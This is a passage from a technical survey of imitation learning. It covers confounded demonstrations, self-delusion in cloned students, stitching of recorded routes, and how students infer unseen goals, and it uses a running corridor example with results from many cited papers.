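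They also tested three simulated control tasks. In a moon-landing game, the controls for the left and right engines could be swapped. In the other two tasks, a two-legged body had to run at a hidden target speed and a four-legged one had to reach a hidden location, and the student received only noisy hints about the target. Even with a memory, the cloned student did far worse than one trained with the hidden information. The new method clearly beat cloning on all three tasks, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. GAIL, which in theory can also overcome the problem, beat cloning only in the landing game.

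This method would not help when demonstrators differ only in their preferences. In the corridor with two open exits, each action has the same result whatever the walkers want, so the student's practice would contain no information the encoder could use to separate those who go left from those who go right. The policy would again take each exit half of the time. The four-legged body could discover its hidden location only because the simulator provided evidence of it.

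Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough if every demonstration includes every action in every state infinitely often. A designer could then measure how the environment behaves within each recording and compare new experience with those measurements. People who walk to an exit and leave don't provide such data. In some cases no method can succeed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers image-only recordings of drivers who react to car horns, and gives an algorithm that decides from a causal diagram whether imitation is possible.

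Later work has mostly refined the assumptions about what is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates information that only the expert has from disturbances that affect states and actions but that the expert doesn't see. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) instead changes the demonstrations, replacing a share σ of the experts' actions with random ones so that a model can learn how the environment works separately from what the experts intend. The paper describes this as breaking the link between intent and action, but the link is only weakened when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5, a left-goer in the corridor would drift left with probability 0.65 and a right-goer with probability 0.35. One left drift would then multiply the odds on "left" by about 1.9 instead of 4.

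### Choosing a goal once

If the hidden variable is a preference, a code that stays fixed for the whole rollout, as in InfoGAIL, is a simpler way to get a student that commits. In the corridor, the designer could draw "left" or "right" with equal probability and have the student follow the matching policy throughout. The probability of a sequence of actions is then

½ × Π P(aₜ | oₜ, left) + ½ × Π P(aₜ | oₜ, right),

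where each product runs over the steps. This is the same distribution that the student produces by conditioning on its own actions. But the student with a code doesn't have to infer its goal from its drifts, since the code already determines it. An accidental drift to the right won't weaken its commitment to the left exit, and a user can choose the code.

A fixed code is a poor way to handle a hidden fact, because a student that drew "the left exit is open" at the start would keep acting on that guess even after finding the door locked. The student needs to revise its guess using what it observes, without treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that their intervening rule does this. The student draws a possible fact from its current belief, does what the expert would do if that fact were true, updates the belief from the result and draws again. This procedure is called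 Thompson sampling, and designers of learning algorithms had long used it as a rule of thumb for balancing exploration with reward.

### Asking the student to succeed

A user may also give the student an outcome to aim for. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can create a false belief before the student acts. In the corridor with locked exits, every recording that ends at the left exit comes from a day when that exit was open. A student asked to leave by the left exit will therefore act as if it were open today, even though the user's choice of exit gives no information about the lock.

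Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether a student can lose its false beliefs by training on its own attempts. Their student was a small transformer that had to open a padlock by flipping its 15 switches, one per turn. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The recorded experts always knew the full code, so they never needed trial and error. After pretraining on these games, the student expected the lock to open once it had flipped some of the five switches that changed, although it was only guessing their settings.

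The researchers used KL divergence to measure the gap between the predicted and true chances of opening the lock. After pretraining it was 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, which is the gap between certainty and a one-in-four chance. They then trained the student further on its own games, labeled with what had happened, and the gap fell to 0.177 nats. Success rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training greatly reduced the student's delusion about its guesses but hardly improved the guesses themselves. A student trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games, so the expert recordings helped even though they also caused the delusion.

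Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, in which the student is wrong about its own future behavior. They call this predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half of the time, and all other sequences lose. The recordings come from players who choose at random. Three diamonds occur in ½ × ¼ = 1/8 of their games, and wins after a heart start occur in ½ × ½ = 1/4, so one-third of all wins begin with a diamond.

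A student asked to win copies these proportions and starts with a diamond only one-third of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would always play two more, because no other continuation appears among the wins. It avoids the best opening because random players usually waste it. The student wins

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔

of its games, when it could win all of them. If it retrains on its own wins, half of which begin with a diamond, its success rises to 3/4. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy, provided that the original players tried every action in every situation.

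This matters for mixed demonstrations because the demonstrators often differ in skill as well as goals. A student trained on experts and novices might avoid a route that novices can't complete, even if the student could.

Their experiment used tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, starting from a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to win and given the first move, the student scored 0.71 on average, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Incoherence, by their measure, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory guarantees a decrease only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict it, but the improvement in play may have had causes other than reduced incoherence.

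## Unseen goals that are handed to the student

A student that receives its goal as an input doesn't have to infer it, but may still fail if the goal never occurred in training. Researchers have given students unseen goals as latent codes, goal states, videos and written instructions. The form of the input limits which goals a user can express, and the training data largely determine which of those goals the student can reach.

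### A code between two lanes

A code with two values, one for each exit of the corridor, cannot represent a third exit. Giving the code a third value before training would not help, because InfoGAIL's discriminator ties codes to recorded behavior and no recorded walker used a third exit. The extra value would come to represent some variation on the recorded walks.

Li and colleagues tried a code that their student had not received in training. In their turning task, the code [1, 0] produced a turn from the outside lane, and [0, 1] produced a turn from the inside lane. When they set the code to [0.5, 0.5], the car took a path between the two. They conclude that the method can generalize "to some extent" to cases not in the training data.

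This is interpolation, which means filling in values between known ones. The first layer that receives the code multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results, so the blended code contributes

0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂,

exactly halfway between the contributions of the two trained codes. Later layers can bend this value, but a smooth network will usually turn a halfway input into steering somewhere between the two demonstrated turns. The car stayed on the road because the space between the lanes is also road. In the corridor, the same blend would lead into the wall between the exits, and in the passing task it might steer toward the car ahead.

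Of the three kinds of unseen goal, the blended turn is at most a new outcome in a known environment, made from two known parts. It is arguably only a new route, since the car gets around the same bend. The evidence is also limited to a plot of the paths, with no measured score.

### Goal states in a familiar room

Goal states can express more than codes, because a user can give the student any state that its sensors could record, including being at a third exit. Hindsight labeling also trains the student to reach many outcomes that no demonstrator intended. For example, some training windows end at the door halfway along the corridor, so their goal is "beside the door". The student has therefore practiced walking to the door, although it has no examples of stopping there. "The door is open" would be a new outcome in the stricter sense, because no recording contains an open door.

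Lynch and colleagues tested Play-LMP on 18 tasks that are closer to the first case. Some start-goal pairs were probably new in detail, because they came from held-out demonstrations, but the operator had handled the same objects in the same playroom for hours. The success rates therefore show only that a student can reach familiar kinds of outcome without task labels. Lynch and colleagues leave new objects and environments to future work.

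### Joining two recorded routes

Suppose some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, but none goes from A to C. Combining the two to get from A to C is called stitching. The start-goal pair is new, but the environment and every part of the route are known.

Suppose the corridor's second entrance, whose users all left by the right exit, opens onto a side passage. Walkers there head east to reach the junction, while walkers from the main entrance head north. A student that starts in the side passage and is given "left exit" as its goal should walk east to the junction and then turn left, and the recordings contain examples of both steps.

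Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, explain why goal-conditioned cloning is not guaranteed to find this route. As with mixed demonstrations, they assume that the recordings come from several policies and that each policy's context, such as a goal, an instruction or a user, was not stored. Hindsight goals always come from the same recording as the action, so the training loss contains no term for the pair "side passage, left exit". A student that walks east when given that pair has the same training loss as one that walks into a wall. More recordings from the same people would not change this, because the pair would still never occur.

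A student with no goal input and no memory does better here by accident. If equal numbers of people use each entrance and half of those from the main entrance turn left, a quarter of all walkers at the junction turn left. A perfect clone that sees only the current cell turns left a quarter of the time wherever it started, so a quarter of its walks from the second entrance end at the left exit, although no demonstrator took that route. Ghugare and colleagues define the problem by comparing a student's success on start-goal pairs that the memoryless clone can produce with its success on pairs that occur within a single recording.

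Some reinforcement learning methods can find the missing route by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state. This lets value pass from one person's recording to another's through a state they share. Suppose that reaching the left exit is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Walkers from the main entrance show that the junction is one step from the left exit, so the junction is worth 0.9. A walker from the second entrance shows that the end of the side passage is one step west of the junction, so the end of the passage is worth 0.81, even though this walker turned right at the junction.

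### Success for the wrong reason

Cloning can succeed on unseen pairs of start and goal, even without a guarantee. Ghugare and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent history and a goal, on a problem with five states and two actions. In three of ten training runs, the network reached the goal from a start never paired with it. In those runs, it had learned to ignore the goal in the starting state and take the action that every recording took there, which happened to be right. In the seven that failed, it had learned to ignore the starting state and take the action that usually went with the goal.

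The corridor student could also do either of two things in the side passage, because two rules fit all of the recordings. It might follow the rule "here, people walk east" and reach the junction, or the rule "people who want the left exit walk north" and hit the passage wall.

When the researchers changed the recordings so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. On a seven-state problem, the same change reduced successful runs from ten out of ten to none. The equivalent change in the corridor would be to add walkers who head west from the side passage to a kitchen, so the student has to consider both its position and its goal. Success on an unseen pair is therefore weak evidence of stitching unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

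An older set of maze benchmarks was used to measure stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of its test pairs already occurred in the training data. They collected new data in the same mazes, moving either a rolling ball or a four-legged body through them. Each data-collecting policy stayed within its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others, and the tests required travel between regions.

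The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the goal, both performed poorly. Ten times as much data hardly improved the Decision Transformer's results in the ball mazes, and adding layers had no effect. We would expect this from the argument about missing pairs, since neither change adds a recording that crosses from one region to another.

### Writing the missing pairs into the data

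Ghugare and colleagues propose changing some of the goal labels before training:

1. Sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states, using k-means clustering.
2. Draw a state, the action taken there and a later state that serves as the goal.
3. Half of the time, pick another state from the same group as the goal, which may belong to a different recording.
4. Follow that recording forward and use one of its later states as the new goal.
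5. Train the student to predict the original action for the new goal.

In the corridor, the method might sample a step east in the side passage with the junction as its goal. It then finds another walker at the junction, follows that walker to the left exit and labels the step east with "left exit", which adds the missing pair to the training data.

This improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks. With images as input, it improved RvS on all four tasks tested and the Decision Transformer on three. One of the image tasks required a new outcome instead of a new pair. The student had to collect two keys for a total reward of 2, but the recordings again contained all the parts, because two policies had each collected one of the keys for a total reward of 1.

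The method depends on a good measure of distance. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together on a map, but a traveler at one can't continue along a recording that starts at the other. If the clustering puts both points in one group, some of the new labels will be wrong. Ghugare and colleagues assume that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, and they list the need for a suitable distance measure as a limitation.

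Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, change how the student encodes states but not the goal labels. While the policy learns by cloning, its encoder also learns to predict the encoding of a state k steps later in the recording. The method draws k at random with an average of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. States that often follow one another end up with similar encodings.

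The left exit often follows the junction, so the student would encode the two similarly. If it were given "left exit" as its goal in the side passage, its input would be nearly the same as for the junction, which it has practiced reaching from there. The encodings of the two exits must still differ enough for the student to choose between them once it reaches the junction. Lawson and colleagues report the best average result among the methods they compared on OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks. Predicting only the next state helped little, because it doesn't connect states that are many steps apart.

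### How far stitching goes

Cloning can sometimes reach unseen pairs, but other methods did better in tests reported by *MSPR* (2026). The tests used OGBench datasets made of short fragments, none of which reaches the test goals. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged body, plain goal-conditioned cloning scored 45 out of 100, the paper's new method scored 78, and HIQL, which learns values and uses them to choose intermediate goals, scored 93.

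The problem gets harder with distance. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that a cloned flow policy did moderately well in smaller mazes but poorly in larger ones, where a route has to join more fragments. To address this, the paper generates new goals with a learned model of which states tend to follow which. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead generates intermediate goals when the student acts. This worked better than policies without intermediate goals in most environments, but HIQL still did better on some of the stitching tasks. The paper suggests that HIQL did better there because learned values can carry information about the goal from one fragment to another.

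All of this is easiest to explain with two recordings that pass through the same cell, but that rarely happens outside small grids. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which almost never does. The paper calls stitching exact if the recordings share a state and generalized if the student has to bridge a gap between them.

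They tested both with agents that moved boxes on a grid. The agents learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, so the results apply only indirectly to cloning. To test exact stitching, they divided the grid into quarters. In training, the agent moved boxes to a neighboring quarter, and in the test it had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. An agent trained with TD learning did this almost perfectly with one box but never with four.

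The failures with several boxes show how a new start-goal pair can lead to new observations. The agent should move all the boxes to a neighboring quarter first and only then to the goal. If it carries one box ahead and leaves the others behind, the boxes are spread over the grid in a way that never occurred in training, so the agent has to handle an unfamiliar state as well as an unfamiliar goal.

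In a second test, agents that had trained with one of three boxes already in place had to move all three. All the states they could meet were familiar. Most of the agents did well, including some that did not use TD learning, and larger networks reduced the difference between training and test results. Larger networks did not help in the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, which may be due to the kind of training or the kind of test, since the two studies differ in both.

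### A video as the goal

Some goals are hard to show in one picture. An image of a player beside a pile of wood doesn't show whether the player was supposed to chop the tree or only walk to it. *GROOT* (2023) presents a Minecraft agent that takes a reference video instead. In training, one part of the network encodes a stretch of gameplay, and another learns to reproduce the player's actions from that encoding. If a recording contains only video, a separate model estimates the actions. The encodings form a goal space learned without text labels, and a user selects a goal in it by supplying a video.

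Lynch and colleagues mention that Play-LMP's recognition network could also be used at test time to imitate a complete sequence, but they did not test this.

However, a video contains more than the goal, so the encoding of a clip of someone chopping wood in the snow might also capture the snow or the player's habit of jumping. In its limitations section, *GROOT* describes its agent as quite sensitive to the choice of reference video. It attributes this to a goal space that may not match what people mean by the video, and suggests using labeled examples and human preferences to improve the match.

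Its successor, *GROOT-2* (2024), combines labeled and unlabeled recordings, and its benchmark has 100 Minecraft tasks in eight families. The agent performed about equally well on most tasks whether it received text or a video. This suggests that the labels helped connect the two kinds of input, but it is not strong evidence about unseen goals. Players had probably done most of these tasks in the recordings, so the agent mainly had to repeat known kinds of behavior in a newly generated landscape with the same objects and rules.

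### Instructions that recombine known parts

Written instructions make it easy to request new goals, because a user can recombine familiar words. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tests such requests on π0.5, a general robot policy that takes camera images and instructions. After further training on the ten tasks of LIBERO-GOAL, a simulated benchmark, the policy received five instructions for new outcomes in a familiar environment. Each instruction was made entirely from parts of the training tasks, and one was to put the wine bottle on the stove.

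In some failed attempts, the robot still completed one of the tasks the researchers checked for, usually a demonstrated task that partly matched the instruction. For example, when asked to put the bottle on the stove, it might take the bottle to a place where the demonstrators had put it. Other attempts ended earlier, such as when the robot failed to grasp the object. The policy could also carry out a demonstrated task when the instruction was empty.

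This resembles the five-state problem. "Wine bottle" and "stove" are both familiar, but the student has learned what usually goes with each, not how to combine them. In the kettle example, the scene made the instructions redundant because every instruction said to lift the kettle. That is probably not the cause here, because the LIBERO-GOAL tasks share a scene, and a student that ignored the instruction during training could not have known which task to do.

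*MESA* (2026) describes a way to create the missing demonstrations by combining parts of existing ones. To produce "pick up the apple and put it on the plate", its program can take the grasp from a recording of an apple being put in a drawer and the placement from a recording of a banana being put on a plate. This serves the same purpose as adding new goal labels in mazes. However, the task is no longer unseen once the student has trained on the combined demonstration. The program also requires information about where each subtask starts and ends and what it achieves, which mixed, unlabeled demonstrations don't provide.

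### The same tasks at an unfamiliar desk

The CALVIN benchmark, on which DreamFormer learned from play, can also test outcomes in a new environment. It has four simulated environments, A to D, each with a robot arm at a desk that has a sliding door, a drawer, a light bulb and an LED. The environments differ in the color of the desk and the positions of these items. All robots are tested in D, and training either includes D or uses only the other three. The instructions ask for familiar tasks in both cases, so when D is left out of training, the test combines familiar tasks with a new arrangement of familiar kinds of object.

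Kotb and colleagues compile results for their DreamFormer and several other methods. For each method, the table shows how often the robot completed the first instruction and how many of five consecutive instructions it completed on average.

| Method | First instruction, D seen | First instruction, D unseen | Average of 5, D seen | Average of 5, D unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULC | 88.9% | 41.8% | 3.06 | 0.67 |
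| DreamFormer | 89.1% | 62.3% | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| RT-1 | 84.4% | 53.3% | 2.45 | 0.90 |
| RoboFlamingo | 96.4% | 82.4% | 4.09 | 2.48 |
| GR-1 | 94.9% | 85.4% | 4.21 | 3.06 |

HULC and DreamFormer performed almost equally when D was part of the training data, but HULC's performance dropped far more when it was not. Kotb and colleagues take this as a sign that a world model transfers better than a directly cloned policy. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the world model.

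Leaving out D also reduces the training data, but this probably explains little of the drop. When HULC and DreamFormer trained on D alone, they completed the first instruction 82.7% and 82.3% of the time. Both did much worse in D after training on the three other environments, so having seen this particular desk mattered more than having seen several others.

Small losses on single instructions compound over a sequence. In the unseen environment, GR-1's success on the first instruction fell by 9.5 points to 85.4%, but the share of sequences in which it completed all five instructions fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. If each instruction succeeded independently 85.4% of the time, GR-1 would complete all five in about 45% of sequences, so the chance of failing at each step accounts for most of the difficulty with long sequences.

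RoboFlamingo and GR-1 lost the least. RoboFlamingo builds on a large model trained on images and text, and GR-1 first learned to predict video. Both used only the small part of CALVIN's data that has written instructions, while HULC and DreamFormer used all of it, so Kotb and colleagues advise against comparing the two groups directly. Not every kind of pretraining gives this benefit, because RT-1, whose image network had trained on labeled photographs, lost 31 points on the first instruction. Environment D was unseen by the two strongest methods only in the sense that it was absent from their robot data. The much larger collections used for pretraining may have contained many desks, drawers and sliding doors.

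## Unseen goals that the student must infer from behavior

A student given "left exit" as an input does not have to infer the goal. Predicting where a stranger will end up from their first few steps is harder when they are heading to a place no demonstrator visited. The Bayesian mixture predictor can't do this if its list of goals contains only those in the recordings, because no evidence can raise a goal's probability from zero. The student would have to learn a procedure from the recorded goals that also works for goals between them.

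### A ninth door

Suppose the corridor opens into a hall, where an eight-meter curtain hides eight doors spaced one meter apart. Every recorded walker heads for one of the doors, and each step points at a spot on the curtain. People walk imprecisely, so the spots follow a bell curve centered on the intended door, with a standard deviation of one meter. The student sees the first steps of a walk and predicts where the next step will point.

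One solution is to remember the eight doors. If wᵢ is the position of door i and yⱼ is the spot that step j points at, both in meters, the student gives each door a weight proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ)²), summed over the steps seen so far,

and predicts the weighted average of the doors' positions. The other solution treats every point along the curtain as a possible goal. Away from the ends of the curtain, this amounts to averaging the spots seen so far. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these two kinds of solution the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor.

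The generalizing and memorizing predictors nearly agree on the doors in the training data. After 100 steps toward door 4, the average spot is typically about 10 cm from the door, so the generalizing predictor is off by about 10 cm and the memorizing one by almost nothing.

Now someone opens a ninth door, 30 cm past door 4 on the way to door 5, and a walker's steps point there on average. The generalizing predictor puts the goal 30 cm past door 4. The memorizing predictor puts it 25 cm past door 4 after five steps, 12 cm after ten and 2 cm after twenty. Its error grows with more steps because it assigns more and more probability to door 4, the nearest door on its list.

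Training on the eight doors still slightly favors the student that memorizes them. If both students predict a full probability distribution for each spot, the memorizing student's total log loss over 100 steps is about 1.3 bits lower. Adding doors gives that student more to memorize but shrinks its advantage. With 16 evenly spaced doors behind the same curtain, the advantage falls to about 0.3 bits, and with 32 it almost disappears because the doors are too close together for the steps to distinguish them.

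### How many tasks bring about the switch

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it generalizes. They studied in-context learning, in which a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example paired eight random inputs x with a target, w·x plus noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it.

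The training tasks came from a fixed list, and the researchers varied its length. They then tested the transformer on new tasks drawn from the same bell curve as the listed ones. The memorizing predictor weights the tasks on its list by how well they fit the examples, with essentially the same formula as for the doors. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

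where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y contains their targets, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The list of training tasks does not appear in this formula.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did badly on new tasks, and its error closely matched that of the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. To find where this change happened, Raventós and colleagues trained on more examples without adding tasks. The extra examples made the transformer less like ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 training tasks, and more like it when there were 32,768 or more.

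They also tested tasks midway between two trained ones, much like the ninth door. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did as poorly as the memorizing predictor. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the hidden list grew from 8 numbers to 16, the threshold rose to only about 32,768 tasks, and at 32 numbers it was about 65,536, although the space of possible tasks grew far faster. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but made the network's predictions worse.

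These results complicate the argument that accurate prediction forces goal inference. For a finite list of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, only transformers with higher training loss did well on new tasks. Those transformers also did better on new tasks than a predictor that replaced each remembered task with a small cloud of similar tasks, even at the best cloud size, so blurred memory doesn't fully explain their success. By the same reasoning about training loss, a student that perfectly predicted walks to eight doors would have learned to infer only those eight goals.

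### Why a network might generalize first and memorize later

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their formula for the log odds of memorizing over generalizing is

γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and stored data. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the transformer's behavior. Early in training, the second term dominates and favors the simpler, generalizing solution. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss matters more.

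They tested the formula on estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far, linear regression, and classifying items from labeled examples. Its predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and 92% agreement for classification. These comparisons used sequences from the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how the transformers behave on new tasks.

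Transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalized, then switched to memorizing as training continued. A student could therefore lose the ability to infer unseen goals while its training loss was still improving. Networks with wider layers also memorized more, which the researchers attribute to a weaker preference for simple solutions in larger networks.

The two groups report different results when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that training beyond the threshold only brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, and extending the training of a small transformer to 2 million steps did not change the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks. They plotted this drift for the urn problem, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression result, but it suggests that some apparent thresholds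 depend on when training stops. Under their formula, the switch can also take infinitely long once the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

### From regression to demonstrations

All of these experiments use synthetic prediction tasks. The transformers don't act, the data doesn't come from anyone pursuing a goal, and the new tasks come from the same simple family as the old ones. The threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks is therefore not an estimate of how many goals a robot's demonstrators need to pursue. People's goals also tend to cluster around objects and places. If the hall has only eight doors, a student can reasonably rule out goals between them.

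The sequences were also already separated, with exactly one task in each. A demonstration that has a single goal throughout provides the same grouping, but a continuous recording of play does not.

Two lessons probably do carry over. The first is that more recordings of the same goals can't replace a wider range of goals, and might even make the student worse at inferring new ones, as happened below the threshold in regression. The second is that tests on the trained goals can't show which solution a student has learned, because the two solutions behave almost identically on those goals.

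### Copying one demonstration of a new task

In one-shot imitation, the student receives a complete demonstration of a task and must perform it from a different starting position. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that stacked between 2 and 10 blocks into towers. Each arrangement of blocks was a separate task. A hand-written program recorded 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training tasks, and the researchers kept another 43 for testing.

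Each training example paired two demonstrations of the same task. The student received the whole first demonstration and a single observation from the second, and had to predict the action that followed that observation. It therefore had to find what the two demonstrations had in common, which was the blocks' final arrangement and not their starting positions.

The table gives success rates on the 43 unseen tasks. A stage is one block placed on another. The last two columns compare students that saw the full demonstration with students that saw only its final state. Both groups were trained with DAgger, which uses an interactive expert.

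| Stages | Demonstrating program | Cloning, full demonstration | DAgger, full demonstration | DAgger, final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 46.5% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 38.5% | 36.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

The cloned student did almost as well as the demonstrating program on tasks with up to six stages. It also did about as well on unseen tasks as on trained ones (64.3% versus 65.4% success at five stages). In this setting, working out the goal was much easier than carrying it out. Most failures came from clumsy handling, such as knocking a block off the table. The student built the wrong arrangement in at most 1.1% of attempts at any number of stages, though some attempts failed before such a mistake could show.

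These were new outcomes in a known environment, but each combined familiar moves of putting one block on another. The network's use of attention also helped, by letting it pick out the relevant block regardless of the block's name. After training on one order of a four-block tower, the student succeeded in 82% to 95% of attempts on each of the 24 possible orders. This may be why 140 training tasks were enough here, when the regression transformers needed thousands.

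The final state fully specifies the arrangement, yet students given only that state did clearly worse at five and six stages than students given the full demonstration. Duan and colleagues suggest that they had trouble deciding which block to stack first, information the full demonstration provides. The result was the opposite in a simpler task, where a point had to move to one of ten landmarks. The student that saw only the final state succeeded every time, compared with 85.9% for a student with attention that saw the full demonstration and 50.5% for one without attention. The final state is enough to identify the goal when the route doesn't matter, but a demonstration can also teach a useful order of steps.

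Duan and colleagues could pair demonstrations because they knew the task in every one. In the corridor, this would mean telling the student that two walks led to the same exit, without naming the exit. That is much of what a student trained on mixed demonstrations has to discover. If someone pooled the block demonstrations and lost the task names, nobody could pair them without first working out which ones shared a goal.

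### Agents with a favorite object

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their theory of mind network several past episodes of the same agent, without a label for the agent's goal. In their experiment with goal-directed agents, each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four different objects. An agent received a reward for consuming an object, which ended the episode, and a small penalty for every move. Its preferences stayed the same from maze to maze, and a planner computed its best route.

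After seeing one complete walk by an agent, the network could broadly predict what that agent would do in a new maze. In a harder version, it saw only one step from each of up to ten past mazes. The more steps it saw, the higher the probability it gave to the agent's actual next action. Another version included agents that were penalized heavily for moving. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, the network predicted that it would do so again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would again take whichever object was nearest.

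The network summarized each agent's past in two numbers. Plotting these numbers separated the agents by favorite object, even when the network was trained to predict only the next action. Behavioral cloning trains a student on the same kind of prediction, so this result supports the view that accurate prediction can lead to goal inference.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the network could infer an unseen goal. The researchers drew preferences from a distribution in which an agent nearly always cares about just one of the four objects. A network that memorized four kinds of agent would therefore predict almost as well as one that could infer any mixture of preferences. The test mazes had new layouts and new start-goal pairs, but the agents' favorite objects were familiar.

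The same is true of a later experiment with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and others had both sight and memory. The training set contained 120 agents, ten for each combination of type and favorite object. The test set contained another 120 with the same combinations, so only the random seeds used to train the agents were new.

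With these agents, the researchers found little structure in the network's summaries until they added a penalty on information, similar to the KL penalty in a CVAE. Some dimensions of the summaries then encoded the type of agent, and others encoded its favorite object. The summaries also split the agents with sight but no memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one on the right. The penalty made the differences between agents easier to read, but it didn't distinguish goals from habits.

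In another test, an agent had to reach a different square before going to its favorite object, and the objects sometimes swapped places while the agent couldn't see them. The network saw the whole maze, yet it predicted that the agent would still head back to where its favorite had been, even when the network's training data contained no swaps. Labeling the goal in hindsight as the object the agent reached there would be wrong, because another object had taken the favorite's place. The network's predictions reflected the difference between where an agent goes and what it wants, although the network could have learned only that distant changes don't affect an agent's next few steps.

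Grouping episodes by agent requires less knowledge than pairing them by task, since a designer only has to know who made each recording. But it works only if each person keeps the same goal across recordings. If Anna walks to the street in the morning and the courtyard in the afternoon, the student can't tell which walks share a goal just from knowing that they are all hers.

### Learning the task from rewards

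Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that infers a task from the results of actions. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives the current state and a record of earlier interactions with the task, and learns to predict the best action. After training on many tasks, it also solved tasks outside its training distribution. It explored when it could collect its own data and acted cautiously when it had only a fixed record, without being explicitly trained to do either.

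Every training example needs the best action as its label, so the source of the labels must already know the task or be able to solve it. The interactions are also grouped by task. *Transformers as Decision Makers* describes this method as one case of a general scheme.

In the framework of *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), the environment is drawn at random, one algorithm collects the record, and an expert supplies the actions that the transformer learns to predict.

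This separation may help to avoid self-delusion. If the algorithm that collects the record doesn't know the task, the student has no reason to treat that algorithm's choices as evidence about the task. Counterfactual teaching relies on the same idea. But the student then has to learn from results, such as which slot machine paid out. A walker who wants the left exit leaves no record of a reward, so Lee and colleagues' work is better evidence about inferring hidden facts in new tasks than about inferring what another person wants.

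### Practicing goals instead of watching them

A student might also infer unseen goals without learning from any demonstrations. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent that sets its own goals and practices reaching them. It sees its first demonstration only at test time. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), repeats four steps during training:

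1. Estimate how often the agent has visited each part of the environment, and choose a stored state from the least visited part as the next goal.
2. Let the agent try to reach it, and store the trajectory.
3. Train a critic to estimate which states each action tends to lead to, and train the policy to choose actions that lead to the goal, with a small bonus for randomness.
4. Train an inference network to identify the goal from the agent's own behavior.

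The critic is "contrastive" because it compares two probabilities. For a state s, an action a and a possible goal g, it estimates

log [P(reaching g later | s, a) / P(reaching g in general)].

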